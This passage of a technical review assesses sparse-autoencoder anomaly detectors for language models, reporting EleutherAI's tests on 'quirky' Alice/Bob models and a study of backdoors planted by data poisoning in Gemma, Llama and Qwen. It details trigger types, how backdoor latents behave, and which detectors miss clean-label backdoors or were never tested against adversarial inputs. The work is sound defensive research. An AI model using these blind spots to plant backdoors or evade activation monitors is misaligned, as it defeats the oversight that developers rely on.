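| Surprisal of an unseen latent ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 7.6 nats | 14.5 nats |
| Pairs with at least 22 expected joint firings | about 5,800 | about 7.1 million |
| Latents shared with the nearest unrelated token, at equal rates | 3 | 5 |

With 1,000 trusted tokens, about 99% of ordinary tokens contain an unseen latent, so the unseen-latent count is useless for B. The diagonal distance has the same problem because it mostly reflects the number of unseen latents. About a third of the dictionary has zero variance, and each unseen latent can add as much as 10,000 to the distance. Pair scores can use only pairs that include a dense latent.

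A detector with so little data should rely on common latents. Class averages and the full Bernoulli likelihood can still detect when several of them are missing, and mean surprisal can still detect a broad shift across a text. With a million tokens, the unseen-latent count becomes the best score for B, and the most negative PMI becomes usable for C. Nearest neighbours improve only if the additional tokens include text similar to the inputs being tested. If the system handles one narrow task, a thousand examples may already include such text.

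### Feature splitting

The scores also depend on the dictionary, even when the language model stays the same. In a wider dictionary, several specific latents may replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

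Suppose the punctuation latent, which fires on 12% of tokens, is replaced by three latents that fire on 6%, 5% and 1%. If the rarest one fires on question marks, a question mark's surprisal rises from 2.1 to 4.6 nats, and its contribution to the diagonal distance rises from 7 to 99. The question mark also no longer shares a latent with stored codes for commas. If every latent in the running example split into two equally common ones and $k$ stayed at 64, the summed surprisal of an ordinary token would rise by 44 nats, almost three standard deviations.

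A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several latents even when the model has no finer concepts for them to represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. The same researchers found a two-valued position feature in GPT-2 small spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate sets of prompts. If ten latents share a feature equally, each fires a tenth as often as a single latent would, so its surprisal is 2.3 nats higher.

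Theory suggests that latents could keep splitting as the dictionary grows. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that for an idealised autoencoder with an L1 penalty and an extremely wide dictionary, one optimal solution has a separate latent for each data point. Every training example would then have the same surprisal, $\ln N$, so rarity would carry no information. A strong enough sparsity penalty can stop splitting much earlier, at least in small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested networks of 64 neurons on a task with a known number of features, and found that the number of learned features levelled off as the dictionary grew unless the penalty was weak.

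Changing a dictionary's width does not necessarily change broad comparisons. Karne repeated his comparison of scripts, languages and wordings with dictionaries of 262,000 latents instead of 16,000, and the order of the conditions hardly changed. But he was comparing averages over many sentences, and a fixed threshold for individual tokens would still be wrong after the dictionary was widened.

### Absorption

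In absorption, a general latent stays silent on some inputs because a more specific latent takes over its role. The review illustrates this with two features that have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, where the second occurs only together with the first. Starting from a dictionary with one latent per feature, training can move part of the first direction into the second latent:

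$$d_1 = w_1, \qquad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1, \qquad z_1 = 1-\delta,\; z_2 = 1 \text{ when both features occur.}$$

The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but the activations sum to $2-\delta$, so a larger $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature occurs. This example doesn't prove that training always ends there, but Dorrell derives the broader result that in an optimal dictionary of this idealised kind, no latent can fire only when another is active.

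Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. Removing the word's latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, so the spelling information was still there. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. The measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

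*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every type, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary, so it has to keep some general latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) likewise found less splitting and absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders and in its own tree-structured design than in top-k autoencoders.

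Absorption produces harmless tokens that resemble token E. Suppose a general latent fires on 95% of the tokens where its concept is present, and a specific latent replaces it on the other 5%. If a model gives the general latent a 95% probability of firing on these tokens, the surprisal is 3 nats whenever that latent doesn't fire. If the specific latent is also rare, a detector may count the replacement twice, once because the specific latent fired and once because the general one didn't.

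Less absorption isn't better for every score, though. If a specific latent always fires with its general one, the general latent adds no evidence, but summed surprisal still counts it. A Chow-Liu tree could correct for this if it links the two. Matryoshka dictionaries may therefore suit dependence models better than plain sums, but no published experiment appears to have compared them.

Absorption doesn't explain every missing latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that adding adjectives switched off a noun's latents at broadly similar rates in Matryoshka and other autoencoders. About 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had pre-activations close to zero on the noun. Many missing latents therefore come close to activating, and a detector could give their absence less weight than the absence of latents with strongly negative pre-activations.

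### Changing k or the random seed

Changing $k$ alters the scores directly. If all latents fire equally often, a token in the running example has a summed surprisal of 355 nats with $k = 64$ but 200 with $k = 32$. Each latent fires less often at the lower setting, which raises the surprisal of each active latent, but the sum has half as many terms.

The number of latents that can fire also changes what they represent. The review cites evidence that latents mix correlated features when too few can fire, and form different, poorly defined mixtures when too many can. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption when more latents were active, and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their tests.

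The random seed matters too. The best measurement of its effect is from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2, each with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents, the same number as in the running example. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%.

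The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. These figures imply that about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. Those three can add as much as 18 nats to the summed surprisal, which is more than its standard deviation, so the choice of seed could change which tokens exceed the threshold. The unstable latents contribute little to the model's predictions and often respond to fragments of words, so much of this variation may have nothing to do with unusual behaviour.

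| Autoencoder on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Unstable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 32 | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| Top-k | 64 | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 83.3% |

JumpReLU seems the best compromise here, since it had far fewer unstable latents than top-k with 64 active and explained almost as much variance. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the top-k dictionary, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

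The evidence on dictionary width is mixed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match in another run fell from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768, although $k$ also doubled between the last two widths. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable latents in wider dictionaries at one layer of GPT-2 and many more at one layer of Pythia. Their matching rule lets several latents match the same one, which makes matches easier to find in a wide dictionary.

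Unstable latents from different runs may describe the same thing in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when several latents represent a continuous concept, different runs can divide it up in equally valid ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered similar subspaces, which supports this argument. Scoring latents in groups might therefore be more reproducible than scoring them individually.

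Training can also reduce the problem. The method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires, and it learned more consistent latents than top-k did. But a latent's rarity then partly reflects the firing frequency the trainer chose, which makes surprisal harder to interpret.

### Dead latents

Dead latents make a dictionary effectively narrower. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, trained autoencoders on 50,000 gradients for a single concept, with $k$ fixed at 32. Widening the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents raised the number ever used from 1,497 to 9,228, so the share in use fell from 73% to 14%. *Med-SegLens* (2026) also found more splitting and more dead latents in wider dictionaries for a medical imaging model.

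The share of dead latents varies greatly between networks. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents for GPT-2, 72% for AlphaFold3, and 20% to 80% for the protein model ESM3, depending on the layer. One can predict the risk before training from the ratio of the mean activation's size to the variation around it. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two types of death at initialisation.

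If 70% of the latents in the running example were dead, 4,915 would remain, with a mean firing rate of 0.013. Surprisal at the mean rate would fall by 1.2 nats per latent. Two unrelated tokens would share 0.83 latents by chance instead of 0.25, and the average pair of live latents would fire together 170 times in a million tokens instead of 15. The statistics would be easier to estimate, but the code might separate concepts less well.

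Dead latents also distort smoothing. Setting $\alpha$ from the Good-Turing estimate divides the expected unseen firings among all latents with a count of zero. If 12,000 of these are dead and 800 can fire, each of the 800 gets a rate 16 times too low, which adds 2.8 nats to its surprisal. To avoid this, one can run the autoencoder on a large sample of its own training data and exclude latents that never fire on it, but still raise an alarm if one of them fires later.

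### Choosing and combining scores

Raw scores should be compared only within one dictionary, at the same layer and value of $k$. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, feature counts changed with the autoencoder's settings but remained comparable between networks when the settings were identical. No similar experiment on anomaly scores seems to exist. A detector can use two dictionaries together if it first converts each score to a conformal p-value. Training the second dictionary with a different seed would then show whether an alarm depends on an arbitrary choice of latents.

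The dictionary should also suit the text. Dorrell applied his optimality condition to an autoencoder trained on English web text. Among 14 million pairs of latents, none violated the condition on the training distribution or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, a latent that normally marks French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. If a batch produces many such violations, it may need a new dictionary before anyone interprets its scores.

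Capping each latent's contribution keeps one rare latent from determining the score. With a cap of 9.2 nats, an unseen latent counts the same as one that fires once in 10,000 tokens. This makes B even harder to detect in the sum, so the unseen-latent count should remain a separate score. The cap should also apply to groups of latents with nearly identical encoder directions, since their contributions can add up to a large total even when each is capped. The derivations support a cap, but nobody appears to have tested one on sparse codes.

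A pair score should leave out pairs with fewer than about 22 expected joint firings, because their zero counts mean little. With the power-law firing rates above and a million trusted tokens, this removes about 95% of all possible pairs and reduces the table to about 30 MB. But it removes only about 300 of the 2,016 pairs on a typical token, because most of the latents active on a token are common ones. The sum over the remaining pairs would still have a standard deviation of about 21 nats, so the detector should use the most extreme pair instead. No experiment has tested this rule either.

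Evidence about which latents fire can be combined with evidence about how strongly they fire. For a probability model the two parts add up exactly:

$$-\ln P(z) = -\ln P(S) - \ln P(\text{strengths} \mid S).$$

Scores that are not log probabilities need rescaling before they are added. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), which detects faults in industrial systems, subtracts each score's mean on normal data, divides by its standard deviation and adds the results. It doesn't use sparse autoencoders, so it is only a precedent for this rescaling.

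Adding the scores works best when an anomaly affects both. If it raises only one of two independent scores by four standard deviations, it raises their sum by only 2.8 standard deviations. Tokens B to E each have a single kind of abnormality, so separate thresholds suit them better. A detector could check for unseen latents, forbidden pairs, extreme strengths and missing common latents, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, for a total of at most 1%. By the estimates above, B would be flagged, D would barely be flagged, and C would probably be flagged if its latents were common enough. E would not be flagged unless the latent stayed inactive for longer than it does in ordinary text. This combination is also untested on language models.

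## What tests on language models show

In the most direct test of these scores on a language model, EleutherAI applied the unseen-latent count and the diagonal Mahalanobis distance to a model that had learned a second, unreliable way of answering questions. Neither score beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, which did no better than chance on half of the tasks. However, the test's design limited how much any score could outperform the others.

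### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The models come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could if the prompt named Alice, and to follow a rule of thumb that is right on only some questions if the prompt named Bob. Bob's way of answering is the anomaly, and the experimenters know exactly when the model is using it.

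"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tested anomaly detection on models finetuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains "Bob" but not when it contains "Alice". The detector used only Alice's answers to easy questions as trusted data. It fitted one Gaussian to the outputs of small probes at every layer and scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance. It then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so normal test inputs also differed from the trusted data, as they would if people could check only the easy cases. The average AUROC was 0.95.

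A detector could get a perfect score on that test just by checking for the word "Bob", so EleutherAI made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Fine-tuning used all 32 names, but the trusted data contained only four of the Alice-like ones. The test data used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so a detector could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar. Trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter. On Mistral 7B, Johnston and colleagues found that the additional names made detection worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition.

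EleutherAI thought sparse codes might help because different latents should fire if Alice's and Bob's answers draw on different concepts. But it also saw that the model might work out both answers to every question and choose between them at the end. The same latents could then fire in both cases, and one could see the difference only by intervening on the latents and watching the output.

### The sparse autoencoder test

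The test took place between August 2024, when EleutherAI announced its plan to try autoencoders, and April 2025, when Johnston and colleagues published the results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the quirky datasets. They then computed codes at layers 23 and 29 with a top-k autoencoder trained on the base model, which had not been trained on the Alice and Bob examples.

The table gives the AUROC for each task, with scores combined across layers. The population task is to judge whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The inference task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

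| Task | Did Llama learn the quirk? | Raw activations, Mahalanobis | Codes, diagonal Mahalanobis | Codes, unseen-latent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | Yes | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| City populations | Yes | 0.491 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
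| Hemisphere of a city | No | 0.517 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Inference | No | 0.532 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Science quiz (SciQ) | No | 0.365 | 0.393 | 0.455 |
| Average over all ten | | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.737 |

The averages are misleading because no task had an AUROC near 0.74. Detection was almost perfect on arithmetic and no better than chance elsewhere. The averages also include three tasks on which Llama never learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. Excluding those tasks raises the averages to 0.857, 0.843 and 0.846 but doesn't change how the scores compare.

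The differences between the three scores on Llama mean very little. The raw Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on Mistral in EleutherAI's first report and 0.816 in the 2025 paper, a gap several times larger than any of those differences.

The test had little chance of showing an advantage for sparse codes. The raw distance was already close to perfect on arithmetic. Population and sentiment were the only tasks where the model had learned the quirk and the raw distance failed to detect it, and both SAE scores failed there too. Because the raw distance also failed, a missing latent in the dictionary is probably not the main reason the SAE scores did.

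Johnston and colleagues report that the AUROCs of the unseen-latent count and the raw distance have a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. They take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. But any two detectors that solve arithmetic and fail at everything else will have a correlation near 1. Among the five non-arithmetic tasks in the table, the correlation is only about 0.5, and five points are too few to support a conclusion.

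The arithmetic results bear on the objection that a dictionary may lack a latent for a new anomaly. The unseen-latent count had an AUROC of 1.000, so Bob's questions activated more unseen latents than Alice's in practically every comparison. The dictionary came from a model without the quirk, yet some of its latents responded to the quirk. Perhaps fine-tuning reused concepts that the base model already had, such as the difference between two kinds of character.

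The scores did not depend on Bob being wrong. The unseen-latent count averaged an AUROC of 0.747 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.715 where their answers differ. In principle, mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this result, but it could also mean that the detectors respond to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, regardless of what the model then does with that information.

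### How far apart Alice and Bob are

EleutherAI looked for a property of the activations that would explain where detection works. The best one it found compares the distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation with the total variance at that layer:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all test activations, both Alice's and Bob's, and its trace is the sum of the variances across all dimensions. The AUROC of the raw Mahalanobis distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $S$. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception above 0.1, perhaps because its correct answers reversed between the trusted and test data.

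Modeling an activation as 4,096 independent Gaussian dimensions with equal variance produces a similar curve. Alice's squared distances then average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If $S$ is 0.01, Bob's average is 41 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. If $S$ is 0.1, his average is about 420 higher, and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. The close match with the measured limits is partly luck, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

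The direction of the shift also matters, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along the shift, whereas $S$ divides by the total variance. A small shift in a direction where normal activations barely vary could therefore be easy to detect despite a low $S$. This may explain three exceptions EleutherAI found, all in particular layers of Mistral, where the AUROC was fairly high although $S$ was low.

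On Llama's population and sentiment tasks, sparse codes did not produce a clear alarm, although they were supposed to help detect shifts that are small compared with the total variance. By the earlier derivation, a rare latent can add only 32 to the squared distance on raw activations but 9,999 to the diagonal distance on the code, so even a small shift could produce a clear alarm if it activated a rare latent.

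The two models seem to represent the same quirk quite differently. On Mistral's population task, the direction of greatest variance at layer 16 clearly separated Alice from Bob, and the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones. Llama learned the quirk from the same training, but with less separation between Alice and Bob.

Llama's quirks were also weaker. EleutherAI measured a quirk's strength by how far changing the name moved the model towards the other character's answers. Llama was less confident than Mistral on non-arithmetic tasks and leaned more towards the correct answer even for Bob. Quirk strength correlated with the AUROC of the raw distance at 0.75 on Llama, but only 0.15 on Mistral. Weak quirks can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's sentiment quirk was strong and still went undetected.

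A defender cannot compute $S$ in advance, because doing so requires examples of Bob. EleutherAI checked whether $S$ could be predicted from the variance of the model's outputs, which a defender could measure without labels. This variance accounted for only 21% of the variation in $S$. A detector fitted to trusted data may work perfectly or not at all, and a defender can learn little from the trusted data about which to expect.

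### Two layers and a borrowed dictionary

EleutherAI used layers 23 and 29, which may not have been the best choices. For raw activations on Llama, the best single layer was 10, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.621 on city populations, compared with 0.491 for all layers combined. The gain is small, and the researchers could identify that layer only by using the test labels.

Layer 29 might also be too early for an autoencoder to capture the switch between Alice and Bob. In Mistral, which has as many layers as Llama, EleutherAI found a connection between the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) of layers 30 and 31 that seemed to play a large part in this switch on several tasks. If the switch happens equally late in Llama, the latents at layer 29 would contain the information it depends on but not its result.

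It's hard to say how much using the base model's dictionary hurt detection, because nobody trained a second dictionary on the fine-tuned model for comparison. The normalising flow, also trained on the base model, gives indirect evidence. Scoring inputs by how improbable they were under the flow's own distribution gave an average AUROC of only 0.581 on the fine-tuned model. Scoring them by the Mahalanobis distance of the flow's outputs, with the mean and covariance computed on trusted data, gave 0.737. On subtraction, the first method's AUROC was 0.426 and the second's was 1.000.

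EleutherAI concluded that fine-tuning, or the unusual prompts, had moved the activations away from the distribution that the flow had learned. Sparse codes probably have the same problem. A defender can reuse the base model's dictionary, but should not reuse the firing rates measured on that model, because they would make every input to the fine-tuned model look slightly unusual. Both SAE scores avoided this problem because their statistics were computed from trusted data.

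EleutherAI also ran the autoencoder test on only one model. Mistral would have been more informative, because the raw distance did fairly well but not perfectly on several tasks there, which left room for a better score to improve on it. On hemispheres, for example, the raw distance's AUROC averaged 0.81 over the layers.

### Other detectors on the same models

Johnston and colleagues compared many kinds of detector on Mistral and Llama. One was the local outlier factor, which is related to nearest-neighbour distance and tests whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. They also tried attribution features, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if an attention head's activation were replaced with its average. Because these features describe how activations affect the output, they might reveal a difference in mechanism that the activations themselves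 do not.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on raw activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on raw activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis on raw activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis on attribution features | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Unseen-latent count | not tested | 0.737 |
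| Diagonal Mahalanobis on sparse codes | not tested | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | not tested |
| Sensitivity to rephrased prompts | 0.506 | not tested |

The best detector, quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test data. It applies the rescaling that would give the trusted data equal variance in every direction to the test data, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. If half of the test inputs are Bob's, that direction is likely to separate Bob from Alice. The score combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

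Even this detector worked on only one of the two models for city populations, with an AUROC of 1.000 on Mistral and 0.538 on Llama. On Llama's sentiment task it reached 0.789, against 0.541 for the raw Mahalanobis distance and 0.454 for the unseen-latent count. Llama's activations therefore contained a usable sign of Bob on that task, although the raw Mahalanobis distance and both SAE scores did not detect it. One detector fitted only to trusted data came close, with an AUROC of 0.741. It applied the local outlier factor to a variant of the attribution features that estimates how interventions in the model would affect a probe's accuracy. Quantum entropy might also work on sparse codes, where it would identify latents that vary more in the test data than in the trusted data.

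Attribution features usually did worse than activations, but they sometimes worked where activations failed. On Mistral's inference task, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on raw activations and 0.957 on attribution features. This result fits EleutherAI's suggestion that a model may compute both answers and then choose. It is also the clearest evidence in these experiments that an input can produce ordinary activations through an unusual mechanism, in which case no score computed from the SAE latents would help. Simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve detection overall.

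Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. They think such detectors could be useful in low-stakes settings, where a weak detector is better than none, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic benchmarks. They also suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor, because Llama was the more capable of the two models tested. Two models are too few to establish this, and both are small and old by the standards of 2026. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave further work on such detectors a lower priority.

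None of these experiments included an adversary. Inputs optimised against an activation monitor can make it less effective, and EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* states that the team did not test its detectors against such inputs.

### Four kinds of backdoor latent

Backdoor research also provides evidence. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, published in August 2026, Yizhe Zeng and colleagues studied which latents carry a backdoor's effect. Their measurements show what an anomaly detector would have to pick up, though they did not test one.

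Backdoors were planted in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a style of writing. In "dirty-label" attacks, the trigger was in training examples whose labels had been changed to the one the attacker wanted. In "clean-label" attacks, it was only in examples that already had that label, so every label stayed correct. The three models, three trigger types, two attack types and three datasets made 54 combinations.

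For each backdoor, the researchers ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. On news classification with Gemma and dirty labels, the trigger alone moved the model's preference towards the attacker's label by 0.3 to 0.7 logits (raw output scores). The poisoned weights alone moved the preference by at most 2.9 logits, and the trigger and poisoned weights together moved it by 15 to 27.

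Zeng and colleagues then selected the 60 latents that contributed most to this change. A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by how strongly its direction favours the attacker's label over the original one. They sorted these latents into four types by mean activations, and one example of each is below.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
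|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction latent becomes strongly active only when the poisoned model receives an input with the trigger. A suppressed latent is normally active but becomes inactive under the same conditions. A weight-modified latent changes once the model is poisoned, with or without the trigger. Mixed latents are all the others, typically ones that already fire on normal inputs and fire more strongly with the trigger.

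The two kinds of attack used these types in different proportions. The counts below are for Gemma on news classification, with 60 latents for each backdoor:

| Attack and trigger | Interaction | Mixed | Suppressed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, rare token | 35 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, style | 29 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Clean-label, rare token | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
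| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Clean-label, style | 16 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

Across all 54 combinations, interaction latents made up 47% of the selected latents in dirty-label attacks and 21% in clean-label attacks. Mixed latents made up 19% in dirty-label attacks and 46% in clean-label attacks.

The direction of this difference looks reliable, but its size depends on the settings. A latent counts as an interaction latent only if it is more than twice as active with the trigger in the poisoned model as in any other condition, after a small allowance. The mixed latent in the example just misses this threshold and would count as an interaction latent if the factor were 1.5. On Gemma, the gap between the two kinds of attack was 31 percentage points at the chosen settings and 10 to 21 points at all the others tried.

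The numbers are also inconsistent. A larger allowance makes the rule stricter, which can only reduce the number of interaction latents in a fixed selection. Yet on Gemma, their share in dirty-label attacks rises from 38.5% to 49.1% when the allowance increases from 0.25 to 0.5, then falls to 37.6% at 1.0. The chosen setting is 0.5, where the share is unexpectedly high, so the contrast is probably smaller than the main results suggest.

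### What a detector could notice

Zeng and colleagues report mean activations, not firing rates, so readers can only infer which score could detect each type. A defender also has only the poisoned model, so the trusted statistics would come from the third column of the activation table, and a triggered input's activations would resemble those in the fourth.

The interaction latent rises from an average of 0.4 to 14.1, but which scores would detect this depends on how often it fires on normal inputs. If it fires at full strength on about 3% of them, its surprisal would be 3.6 nats, no more than that of a typical active latent in the running example, so summed surprisal would miss it. A model of co-occurrence could detect 30 such latents firing together if they normally didn't. If the latent instead fires weakly on nearly every normal input, its surprisal would be close to zero, but its strength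 would be 35 times the usual, which the diagonal Mahalanobis distance or a hurdle model should detect easily. The unseen-latent count would miss it in both cases because the latent has fired before.

The suppressed latent resembles token E. If it fires on 95% of trusted inputs, its absence has a surprisal of 3 nats under the full Bernoulli model, and several suppressed latents together could give a clear signal. Comparing the input with the average of its predicted class otherwise detects absences well, but it might fail here. The backdoor makes the model predict the attacker's class, and if the suppressed latent represents the original class, inputs in the attacker's class normally lack it too.

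The mixed latent resembles token D, but the change is weaker. It fires at 1.8 times its usual strength. If its standard deviation is half its mean, that is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which would seldom make a single input stand out. The weight-modified latent barely changes, from 9.5 to 9.8. Its activation is abnormal compared with a clean model, but the trusted data already include the abnormality, so no score fitted to them can detect it.

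Clean-label backdoors should be harder to detect because more of their latents belong to the mixed and weight-modified types. A detector doesn't need all 60 latents, though, and ten that rise from almost zero might be enough. The worst case in the study was Gemma on a dataset of safety-related instructions, where a clean-label attack with a rare token had only one interaction latent. The detector would also have to find these latents among the 131,000 in Gemma's dictionary without knowing the trigger, whereas the study selected them with full knowledge of the backdoor.

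Zeng and colleagues used published autoencoders, not ones trained on the poisoned models, and still found latents that responded specifically to the backdoor. This offers some reassurance that an autoencoder can be useful on a model it wasn't trained on. However, most of the attacks only made a model choose one familiar label instead of another, so suitable latents probably existed already. A backdoor that produced an entirely new kind of behaviour would be a harder test.

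### Ranking latents over a batch

The same study includes a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's label. It compares each latent's mean activation on a batch of suspect inputs with its mean on a small set of clean ones:

$$s_i = \frac{\lvert \mu_i^{\text{suspect}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}} \rvert}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}$ is the latent's standard deviation on the clean inputs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a batch of one input, ignoring $\epsilon$, $s_i^2$ is the latent's term in the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. Averaging over a batch removes much random variation, so it can reveal shifts that are too small to notice on one input. If every input in a suspect batch of 100 contains the trigger, the mixed latent's shift of 1.7 standard deviations is 17 times the standard error of the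 batch mean.

The method works less well when triggers are rare. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 inputs contain the trigger, and that the interaction latent normally fires on 3% of inputs. Then $s_i$ is about 0.6 for the interaction latent and 0.17 for the mixed latent. A harmless on-off latent with a firing rate of 1 in 10,000 has a value of about 1 if it fires once in the batch, so it outranks both. With 1,000 such latents in the dictionary, about ten would outrank both. If a latent never fired on the clean inputs, its standard deviation is zero and its rank depends mostly on $\epsilon$.

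Zeng and colleagues used the ranking to decide which latents to overwrite, then measured how often the attacks still succeeded. Overwriting disabled most of the backdoors, which suggests that the ranking found latents that matter to them. But the replacement values came from a separate model without the backdoor, and the researchers did not measure how well the ranking separates triggered inputs from clean ones. One could test this with the poisoned model alone by ranking latents on one batch and using the highest-ranked ones to score new inputs.
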